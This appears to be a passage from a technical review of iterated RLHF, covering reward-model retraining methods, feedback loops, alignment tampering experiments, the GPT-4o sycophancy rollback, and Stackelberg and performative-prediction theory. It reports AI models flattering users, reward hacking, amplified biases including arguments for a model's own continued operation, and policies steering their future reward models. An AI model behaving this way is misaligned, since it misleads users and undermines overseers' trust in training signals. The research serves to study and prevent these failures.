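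Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, had earlier focused on a different symptom. As PPO continued, their reward model gave the policy's responses increasingly similar scores. At each step of retraining, their method first makes a temporary change to the reward model that widens the gaps between its scores for new responses. It then calculates, from this temporary position, how the old human comparisons would change the weights, and applies that change to the original reward model. By their analysis, old comparisons count for more when learning from them also widens the gaps between new responses. The method is therefore another way of reweighting old judgements. (A different MetaRM, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), learns from a separate set of examples at every iteration and then scores the remaining data.)

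Dou and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 100 prompts per task. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
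| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | not run | not run | 72% |

Each final decline is small enough to be due to chance, but it occurred in all three tasks, and human judges' preferences also fell each time. On the dialogue data, the reward kept rising in the fourth round. The method delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it, and the researchers still needed GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop.

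A wider gap between scores helps only if the scores rank the responses correctly. If two responses score 1.0 and 1.1, changing the scores to 0 and 2 makes the policy learn faster, as we would expect from Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance. But if the lower-scoring response is actually better, the policy learns to prefer the worse response more quickly.

### Letting the reward model read the policy's internal state

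Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. They had found that responses with the same preference label produced more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in deeper layers. This suggests that the policy represents something about quality that a reward model could use.

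R2M adds a small module that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of a response. The reward model relies on its own representation at first and gives the policy's states more weight as training continues. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a preference pair. It trains only the new module and the final scoring layer, so repeating this at every step takes little compute. Because the policy's responses become more alike during training, the loss includes an extra term that favours scores that make one response stand out from the rest.

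R2M raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the win rate of a smaller model's summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. The baseline in both comparisons was RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, with a frozen reward model. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 25.4%, so the states do contain useful information.

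R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores, so if a hacked response scores highest, R2M trains the reward model to favour it even more. Such labels can do harm. A version that used them without the policy's hidden states improved the AlpacaEval result to 31.0% but lowered the win rate for summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that also updates the reward model from its own scores and adds an estimate of the average score for each group of responses.

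R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. Adding the untrained module had first lowered it to 69.2%. These pairs are fixed, so the figures don't measure on-policy accuracy. The reward model can improve on them because it now also receives the policy's hidden states for each response. The Llama policy had already been post-trained, so its hidden states may contain information about human preferences that the reward model lacked. R2M can therefore give the reward model new information, which reweighting cannot, but it provides no evidence of how people would judge a new kind of response.

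It is also unclear whether the reward model benefits from following the policy as it changes. The paper's theoretical bound on the reward model's error has one term for ordinary error and another for distribution shift, and R2M reduces only the first. Huang and colleagues do not report comparing hidden states from the current policy with those from a frozen copy of the starting policy. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from having a second model's view of the text, not from following the policy's changes.

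## How the policy shapes the data that trains its reward model

New human labels add information that neither the policy nor the reward model has, but people can compare only the responses they see, and the policy generates those responses. The policy therefore limits what the next reward model can learn, even when every labeler is careful and honest.

### What a comparison can reveal

Suppose a reward model gives points for quality and points for a harmless-looking trait, such as opening with a compliment:

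r = a · quality + b · trait

Since only score differences matter, b cancels out when both responses open with a compliment, and the label doesn't show whether people like compliments. A pair where only one response has a compliment can show this, unless compliments always come with quality. Suppose the policy's good answers (quality 1) all open with a compliment and its bad answers (quality 0) never do. The gap between a good answer and a bad one is then a + b, so a reward model with a = 2 and b = 0 fits the labels as well as one with a = 0 and b = 2. The two reward models give different scores only to good answers without compliments and bad answers with them, which this policy never writes.

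Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, is a real trait of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, can create a gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses. If a fraction p of the policy's responses has a trait, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 500 are mixed when half the responses have the trait, 180 when 90% do, and 20 when 99% do.

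People can prefer the answer with a trait in most of the mixed pairs without the reward model scoring that trait higher on average, because the strength of each preference also matters. If people favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs and the other answer by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer average about −0.09. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will therefore score the agreeing answers slightly lower on average than the others.

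Shapira and colleagues also calculate how far optimisation then moves the policy. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the fraction of responses with the trait changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's responses that have the trait, m₀ is the average over those that lack it, and Z is the average over all of them. Suppose β is 0.1 and the trait adds 0.1 to the reward of otherwise equal responses. Training then raises the share of responses with the trait from 50% to 73%, but only from 1% to 2.7% if the trait starts out rare.

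A trait that has become nearly universal is hard to remove because p(1 − p) appears in both calculations. If 99.9% of responses have the trait, only about two in 1,000 comparisons pair a response that has it with one that doesn't. Even if the next reward model learned to deduct 0.1 points for the trait, optimisation would lower its frequency only to 99.7%, because the policy hardly ever produces a response without it to reinforce.

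### Auto-induced distributional shift

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced "auto-induced distributional shift" as a general term for cases where a learning system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

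The policy can shift the reward model's inputs or the right answers for those inputs. A change in the policy's style shifts the inputs. If labellers also came to like flattery after reading a lot of it, the right answers would shift too, and the old comparisons would be wrong as well as unrepresentative of the policy's current responses. Krueger and colleagues stress that neither kind of shift is bad in itself. A collision warning system that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes. Iterated RLHF likewise relies on the policy writing better responses for people to compare.

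The reward model is frozen within each round, so the policy earns no extra reward in that round for influencing the next reward model. Krueger and colleagues used very simple problems to test whether learners pursue this kind of delayed gain. Ordinary training didn't lead them to, but adding population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, sometimes did. A developer who starts each round from the best policy of the previous round also selects across rounds, though much more weakly, and this might favor policies that steer their future reward model.

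In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to optimise. Iterated RLHF doesn't guarantee this, and Gauthier and colleagues include a steering term in their theory to represent the policy's influence on its later reward models.

The loop can also preserve errors without any steering. Casper and colleagues warn about a policy that stops producing varied alternatives, and they base this warning on *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels over many rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's summaries. They considered starting each round from the previous round's policy, but reinforcement learning had made its summaries less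 varied, and at one point it strongly favoured summaries that began "[X] reflects". They therefore restarted from the supervised model every time. They mention the problem only briefly in an appendix and say that it needs more investigation, so the original evidence for the warning was thin.

Later work on repeated preference training describes the same loss of variety. *DIVE* (2025) argues that this loss accumulates over iterations, and its method uses responses from all earlier iterations to counter it. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) examines a model that judges its own responses and trains on those judgments with DPO. The model's internal representations of preferred and rejected responses grow more alike with each iteration. The size of each DPO update depends on the distance between these representations, so learning eventually stalls even though the model keeps producing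 new labels.

### A bias that accompanies good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested what happens when an unwanted trait appears in higher-quality responses. They use "alignment tampering" for cases in which a model influences its own preference data in a way that causes RLHF to strengthen unwanted behaviour. Despite the name, the model doesn't need to intend this or know that it is in training.

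In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained a common phrase: helpful, safe answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI", even when it was irrelevant, and poor answers that did not. This policy then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair.

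In 41.21% of the pairs, only the winning response had the bias, and in 0.12%, only the losing response did. When 20 people judged responses to 1,000 of the prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. GPT-4.1 doesn't favor the word itself, since it preferred the version without it in 79.4% of otherwise similar pairs. The judges were choosing better answers, but their labels couldn't include the reason for each choice.

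A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels acquired the bias. Hahm and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new pairs with nearly the same content, where only one version had the keyword, and it scored the biased version higher in 76.9% of them. PPO then raised the share of the policy's responses with the bias from 0.194 to 1.00. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standards, so a developer who checked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded. In further best-of-N tests, the same process amplified nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and arguments for the model's own continued operation.

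### Five rounds with fresh labels

Iterated RLHF is meant to correct errors of this kind, so Hahm and colleagues tried it for five rounds. After each round they took the best policy so far, collected rankings of its responses to 2,560 new prompts and added the resulting pairs to the earlier data. They then trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy. Wolf and colleagues had found that pooling the data and restarting the policy worked best.

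It didn't help in rounds 2 and 3, when the bias rose about as fast as in round 1. It rose more slowly in round 4, and round 5 largely suppressed the increase, but the quality of the policy's answers also improved more slowly. The make-up of the preference data in each round helps to explain this:

| Round | Only the winner biased | Both biased | Neither biased | Only the loser biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
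| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | 0.04% |

The new labels could do little to correct the bias. The percentages imply that of the 2,560 pairs added for round 2, about 2,480 had the bias in both responses, and in the other 80 only the winner had it. The best policy from round 1 used the keyword almost every time, so the judge almost never had a good answer without it to choose. By round 5 the researchers had added 10,240 pairs, yet the pool still contained only about six in which an unbiased response beat a biased one, the same number as at the start. GPT-4.1 would probably have voted against the keyword if the policy had offered similar answers with and without it.

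Hahm and colleagues attribute the later improvement to the falling share of pairs in which only the winner had the bias. The number of these pairs grew from about 2,110 to 2,590, and they still outnumbered the pairs that contradicted the bias by hundreds to one. But they made up a smaller part of the data, which also included many pairs with the bias in both responses. Those pairs could teach the reward model to judge quality by something other than the keyword, so the bias faded even though few labels counted against it.

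The loss of quality probably comes from the restart. Every round begins with the original policy, whose good answers nearly all contain the bias, so a reward that gives less weight to the keyword also reinforces those good answers less. It's also possible that the reward model in round 5, trained mostly on pairs of good answers, had become worse at separating good answers from the initial policy's bad ones. That would slow all learning, so the bias would rise more slowly without any real correction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

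### How much depends on the engineered policy

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created a strong link between bias and quality by training the policy to give harmful advice in its unbiased answers. They say it is an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training. With another policy, whose biased answers were only slightly better than its unbiased ones, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. The rate didn't rise with a further policy whose biased and unbiased answers were about equally good.

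Best-of-N selection can increase bias even when the reward model doesn't favor it. The researchers repeated the best-of-N test with four publicly available reward models that had never seen the tampered data. On pairs with matched content, all four usually scored the version without the keyword higher. Yet the bias still increased as the models selected from more of the policy's responses. One reward model gave matched texts an average of 8.96 with the keyword and 10.53 without it, but gave the policy's own biased responses 6.43 and its unbiased ones −0.11. It scored the biased responses higher because they were better answers.

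Hahm and colleagues also trained two smaller models, in whose answers the keyword was not linked to quality, against reward models that had learned from the tampered preferences. When each policy's answers were at their best, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A biased reward model can therefore pass its bias to a policy that did not start with the link, but these increases were much smaller than the original policy's. The 4-point increase could partly be chance, since it is just under two standard errors if the researchers used 500 test prompts, as in their main experiments.

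These tests suggest that a developer needs to fix the reward model and the policy separately. Comparisons between otherwise similar answers with and without a trait can teach the reward model not to reward it. The policy also needs to produce good answers without the trait, or even an accurate reward model will keep selecting answers that have it. Collecting responses from several policies, as Bai and colleagues did for other reasons, could help fix the reward model if those policies don't all share the trait.

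Changing how the reward model trains was less successful. With InfoRM, the bias rate peaked at 0.59, but the policy's answers beat the initial policy's only 64% of the time. Averaging the weights of several reward models led to a win rate above 90% but a bias rate of 1.00.

Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a policy's responses to a prompt formed two distinct groups, one of which the reward model scored higher. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the engineered policy and 2 for an ordinary one. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the phrase that triggered the biased answers, partly because a reward model can separate good responses from bad ones even when no bias is present.

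Links between style and quality can arise without being engineered. Casper and colleagues note that a model trained on web text may sound more confident when it is correct. If so, the reward model will learn that confidence is good and reinforce it. Such a link is likely to be weaker than the one in the experiment, but Hahm and colleagues found that preference data could clearly increase bias even when only 5% of the pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser.

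### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Sycophancy can enter the data more directly, because people may prefer agreement for its own sake. Shapira and colleagues measured how public reward models score it. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of responses then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The size of the gap may differ for answers that a policy gives without being told whether to agree.

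The best-known case in a commercial product was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback.

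This was a failure of the combined reward in a single update, and OpenAI doesn't describe a loop over several rounds. Users had presumably rated responses by earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the policy's past behaviour did help to shape the signal. In a loop, the more sycophantic model would also collect new approval, a later reward model would learn from it, and the next policy would become more sycophantic still. The episode is evidence that approval can be a poor reward, which would make a loop built on it dangerous.

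OpenAI's update also shows how an evaluation can share the reward's weakness. The company tested it on a small number of users, with measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

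### A habit that spread between model generations

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to a loop. It traces a habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

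During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model writes more such answers and developers reuse some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to repeat the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

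In this loop, the policy's outputs directly shaped later policies. OpenAI notes that reused outputs could also enter preference data, but it doesn't report that any reward model learned to reward goblins that way, so we can't conclude from this case that both models changed together. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to keep goblins out of its responses.

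## The mathematics of the coupled system

Nobody can solve the equations of a full RLHF system by hand, but a simplified system, with one number representing the policy and one or two representing the reward model, is easy to solve. Even this small system can settle on the best response, settle on a bad one, or cycle forever, depending on how the policy and the reward model affect each other.

### A loop small enough to solve by hand

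Suppose a response is a number y, and its true utility to people is U(y) = 4y − y². The best response is 2, with a utility of 4, while 0 and 4 both have a utility of 0. The policy draws its responses from a narrow bell curve with mean m, and training changes only m. In each round, people report the exact utility of the policy's latest responses, and a new reward model trains on those reports alone.

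Let the reward model first be a straight line with a slope and an intercept. The line that best fits the responses around m has the same slope as the utility curve there, which is 4 − 2m. The policy then moves by c times that slope:

m(new) = m + c · (4 − 2m)

The constant c depends on the KL penalty. If the penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective is the same bell curve shifted by s²/β times the slope, where s is the curve's standard deviation, so c = s²/β. With s = 0.1 and β = 0.04, c is 0.25.

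| c | Policy mean in successive rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | Cycles forever |
| 1.25 | 0, 5, −2.5, 8.75 | Diverges |

Each round multiplies the policy's distance from 2 by 1 − 2c, so the loop settles only if c is between 0 and 1. When c = 1, the policy alternates between m = 0 and m = 4, both of which have a utility of 0. The reward model correctly learns at m = 0 that larger responses are better, and at m = 4 that smaller ones are, so a developer who measured on-policy accuracy at the start of each round would get a nearly perfect result. The loop fails to settle because the policy moves too far before the reward model is retrained. More frequent retraining with smaller moves would solve this problem.

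Smaller moves don't help if the reward model has the wrong functional form. Suppose it is now a line through the origin, r(y) = w · y. To match the reported utility of responses near m, it needs w · m = 4m − m², so w = 4 − m. This slope is positive whenever m is between 0 and 4, so a policy that starts at 1 and moves in small steps passes the best response at 2 and continues to 4, where its utility is 0.

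Throughout this decline, the reward model's average score for the policy's current responses is correct, but it ranks those responses incorrectly. Once m passes 2, smaller responses are better but the reward model scores larger ones higher, so its on-policy accuracy falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. A developer who compared only average scores with average human ratings would not notice the drop in accuracy.

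The policy goes wrong because its updates treat w as fixed, although w falls as m rises. After retraining, the average score at m will be (4 − m) · m. The slope of this score is 4 − 2m, which is zero at m = 2. An update that accounts for the policy's effect on the next reward model therefore stops at m = 2, the best response.

| Policy mean m | Slope of the current reward model | Effect through the next reward model | Total | True utility |
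|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

Gauthier and colleagues carry out the same calculation for general models by treating iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game. In such a game, a leader moves first and a follower responds to that move. Here the leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model, with parameters φ. The follower's response φ*(θ) is the reward model that best fits the data the policy generates. If J(θ, φ) is the usual RLHF objective, the leader maximises

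F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Changing θ affects F in two ways, so its gradient has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which methods such as PPO estimate while holding the reward model fixed. The second is the steering term, which measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score. In the example with a line through the origin, the first part is 4 − m. The steering term is m · (−1), because each unit of slope adds m points to the score and raising m by 1 lowers the slope by 1.

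When the reward model is a line with an intercept, the steering term is zero. As m rises, the refitted slope falls and the intercept rises, and their effects on the policy's average score cancel. The steering term corrects an update's direction, not its size, and ordinary updates already point in the right direction here, so foresight would not prevent the cycle at c = 1.

To work out the steering term for individual responses, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions. These come from robust statistics and estimate how a model's fitted parameters would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

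I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

Here ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the reward model's loss on the response y, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. Optimising F is equivalent to ordinary RLHF with the reward r(y) + g · I(y), where g is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to the reward model's parameters.

In the example at m = 3, the reward model has a slope of 1, so it scores a response of 3.1 above one of 2.9, but their true utilities are 2.79 and 3.19. Giving the larger response more weight in training would lower the slope, so the steering term deducts 0.32 points from its reward. Giving the smaller response more weight would raise the slope, so the term adds 0.28 points. The adjusted rewards are 2.78 and 3.18, which are close to the true utilities and in the right order.

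Gauthier and colleagues first assume that people rate single responses, as in the example. They then extend the derivation to comparisons between a response from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy. Suppose the reference response in the example is always 1. A line that correctly predicts people's choices between 1 and a response near m has slope 3 − m, so ordinary small updates continue until m = 3. People like 3 as much as 1, so the policy ends up no better than the reference.

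If the current policy writes both responses, the comparisons give the local slope, 4 − 2m, and small updates stop at m = 2. Wolf and colleagues' procedure collects its pairs this way. The danger of ignoring the steering term therefore depends partly on how developers choose the pairs.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when ordinary updates fail to reach the solution of the leader-follower game. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those responses strengthens its errors. They also describe a version in which retraining corrects each error, but only after the policy has moved to another region that the reward model scores inaccurately.

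In the example with a line through the origin, the reward model's slope is too high by exactly m, so the error grows from 1 to 4 as the policy moves from 1 to 4. This shared error arises even though the labels are perfect, because a straight line through the origin cannot represent the utility curve.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for responses with many dimensions. The reward model is linear, with weight vector w, and the policy always gives its exact best response, w divided by the penalty strength. Each update of the reward model adds a multiple of that response to w, so the response and w always point in the same direction. Under further assumptions, such as a small learning rate, the policy moves outward along this line and settles beyond the best point on it.

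Here the two models' parameters clearly move in related directions, which is harmful because the reward model's random starting weights set the direction and neither model can ever correct it. Large neural networks do not have this simple structure, so the proof doesn't show that the weights of a large policy and reward model move together.

The general theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption on a small neural network and found that it failed at all 81 checkpoints. When several versions of the reward model fit well, the policy alone doesn't determine the next version, which also depends on where training starts.

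### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose to prevent the collapse by adding the steering term back to the reward, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). The exact term requires inverting H, which has a row and a column for every weight in the reward model and is far too large to invert for a language model. They therefore approximate it by asking how one training step on a response would change the reward model's score for that same response. With squared error as the loss, the correction is

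−γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · G(y)

where γ sets the strength of the correction and G(y) is the squared size of the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. On the small network, it changed the policy in nearly the same direction as the formula with the inverse of H, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the approximation, but doesn't show that either formula predicts the result of retraining when the loss isn't convex.

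The approximate correction needs the true utility U, which developers do not have. In the version with squared error, the corrected reward is

(1 − γG) · r + γG · U

If γG is 0.5, the policy trains on an equal mixture of the predicted reward and the true reward. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the policy's access to the true reward rather than from foresight.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a version without U, which estimates the correction from the change in a response's score between the two latest reward models. If retraining lowered the score, the earlier score was probably too high. In the language-model experiment, this estimate had the same sign as the true error for 92.7% of the responses checked.

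However, the substitute's correction disappears when the policy stops changing, because successive reward models become the same. In the example with a line through the origin, the substitute would slow the policy but still let it settle at 4.

### The experiments on collapse

The main simulation uses responses with ten dimensions. True utility has a single sharp peak, and the reward model is a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps, and the reward model trains on the policy's 50 most recent responses, five of which are new. Ordinary updates first moved the policy towards the peak and then away from it. FPO, using the true utility, brought the policy to the peak. The results were similar across five random seeds.

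Ordinary updates also came close to the peak when the reward model kept training on every response so far, but a buffer of 500 responses did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by pooling all the data. But old data helps only if the reward model can fit it. In the example with a line through the origin, pooling would make the slope an average over all the policy's past positions. The slope would still be positive at m = 4, so the policy would continue past that point to responses with negative utility. In the simulation, a larger network mostly eliminated the collapse, which fits this explanation.

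The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, then trained to imitate the response with the highest reward, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the starting model acted as the judge and wrote the reference responses. After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

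| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the judge's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without them, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first difference is large. The second has a one-sided p-value of 0.029, so a gap at least this large in FPO's favour would occur about 3% of the time if both policies were equally likely to win. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, gives about 0.057. Both tests account for chance differences between questions but not between training runs, and all training used one random seed.

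These win rates alone do not demonstrate alignment collapse. Collapse develops over rounds, but the comparisons cover only the final policies. They also leave out the starting model, so it is unclear whether standard training made the policy worse or FPO simply improved it more.

The judge is a copy of the policy's starting model, and it scores a response's utility by the probability it assigns to it, word by word. The first version of FPO therefore favours responses that the starting model would have been likely to write. It may have produced more truthful answers by keeping the policy close to that model, as a stronger KL penalty would.

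The experiment trained only the reward model's final scoring layer and kept the rest of the network frozen. The score is therefore a linear function of fixed features, which makes the convexity assumption more plausible. Freezing the network also limits what the reward model can learn, and collapse was worst under that condition in the simulation. The experiment shows that FPO can be run on a small language model, but not how much foresight would help when the whole reward model retrains, as it usually does in practice.

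### What changes when the reward model leads

Other researchers had already described RLHF as a nested optimisation problem, but not always with the same roles for the two models. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF (2024) also makes the policy the leader, but its algorithm doesn't separate out the steering term. PARL (2024) makes the reward model the leader, so its training takes account of how the policy will respond. SAIL (2024) also starts from a nested problem, but avoids solving the inner part by using the exact relation between a reward and its optimal policy, as DPO does.

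The order determines which model's future changes enter the calculation, but the result also depends on the leader's objective. Suppose the reward model in the example leads, and its slope w moves the policy from 0 to 0.25w. If the objective is to make the policy as useful as possible, w should be 8, which moves the policy to 2. The reward model is then badly wrong, since it gives the best response 16 points instead of 4. If the objective is only accurate prediction, w could be 0. The policy would then stay at 0, where the predicted and true utility are both 0, so the reward model would be perfectly accurate but would not improve the policy.

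*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also puts the reward model on the upper level, and fits it to both human preferences between responses and human-written example answers. The lower-level policy is always optimal for the current reward. The example answers connect the levels because the reward model's fit to them depends on how likely its optimal policy is to write them.

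If Li and colleagues' method uses only a fixed set of preferences, without the example answers, the two levels separate. Fitting the reward model no longer depends on the policy, and the procedure becomes ordinary one-round RLHF. A nested formula therefore makes the two models depend on each other only if the policy affects either the reward model's training data or the measure of its success.

### When retraining settles down

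A more general theory covers any model whose predictions change the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Its example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. In iterated RLHF, the reward model's scores change the policy, which generates the next training data.

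Their theory distinguishes between two goals. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible prediction error on the data it causes. Neither property implies the other. When the predictor moves first, a performatively optimal model is the solution of a Stackelberg game, but for a reward model, performative optimality only means accurate prediction. The reward model with a slope of 0 in the last example is performatively optimal because its error is zero.

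Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a unique stable model if

ε · L / γ < 1

Here ε measures how much the data changes when the model changes, L measures how much the loss gradient changes when the data or the model changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. (This γ is unrelated to the strength of FPO.) The left side is an upper bound on the fraction of the difference between two models that remains after a round of retraining, so if it is 0.5, the difference at least halves each round.

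The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fits iterated RLHF best when the policy restarts from the same weights each round, as in Wolf and colleagues' most successful set-up. If the policy continues from its previous weights, its responses depend on every earlier reward model as well as the latest one.

Restarting is easy to add to the example that uses a line with an intercept. Each round, the policy starts from 0 and moves by c times the latest slope:

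m(new) = c · (4 − 2m)

With c = 0.25, the policy's position goes from 0 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, and eventually settles at about 0.67. Changing the slope by 1 moves the policy by c, and moving the policy by 1 changes the next slope by 2. Each move is therefore 2c times as large as the one before, so the moves shrink only if 2c is less than 1. With c = 0.5, the moves stay the same size and the policy alternates between 0 and 2.

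Using older data can stop this cycle. If the third reward model trains equally on responses near 0 and near 2, its slope is 2 and the policy moves to 1 and stays there. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds than when it uses only the latest data. This is a reason to pool preferences across rounds, in addition to having more data.

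For each of their assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining fails without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses that there is no guarantee if any of the assumptions is missing. Reward models built from neural networks generally violate the assumption of strong convexity, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that iterated RLHF will settle. It does indicate that settling is more likely when the policy changes little in response to each new reward model.

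### Whether the reward must become constant

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about where a loop can settle. In their version, each round fits a reward model to comparisons of the policy's responses, then updates the policy by

πₖ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₖ(y|x) · e^(rₖ(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right side is rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the policy has stopped changing, the factor e^(r/β) must be the same for every response the policy still gives. The reward is then constant on the data, so it no longer ranks any responses. Dong and colleagues conclude that the loop either keeps moving or stops at this degenerate point.

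The result depends on the absence of a fixed KL reference. The update starts from πₖ, so the reference moves with the policy every round. If the penalty always measures distance from the original policy π₀, a policy that has settled satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The reward can now differ between responses, and these differences keep the policy away from π₀. In the version of the example that restarts from 0, the policy settles at 0.67, where the reward model still has a slope of 2.67.

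A constant reward can occur whether training succeeds or fails. When the reward model has an intercept and the policy continues from its previous position in small steps, the reward's slope reaches zero at the best response. With a line through the origin, the slope reaches zero at 4, where utility is 0.

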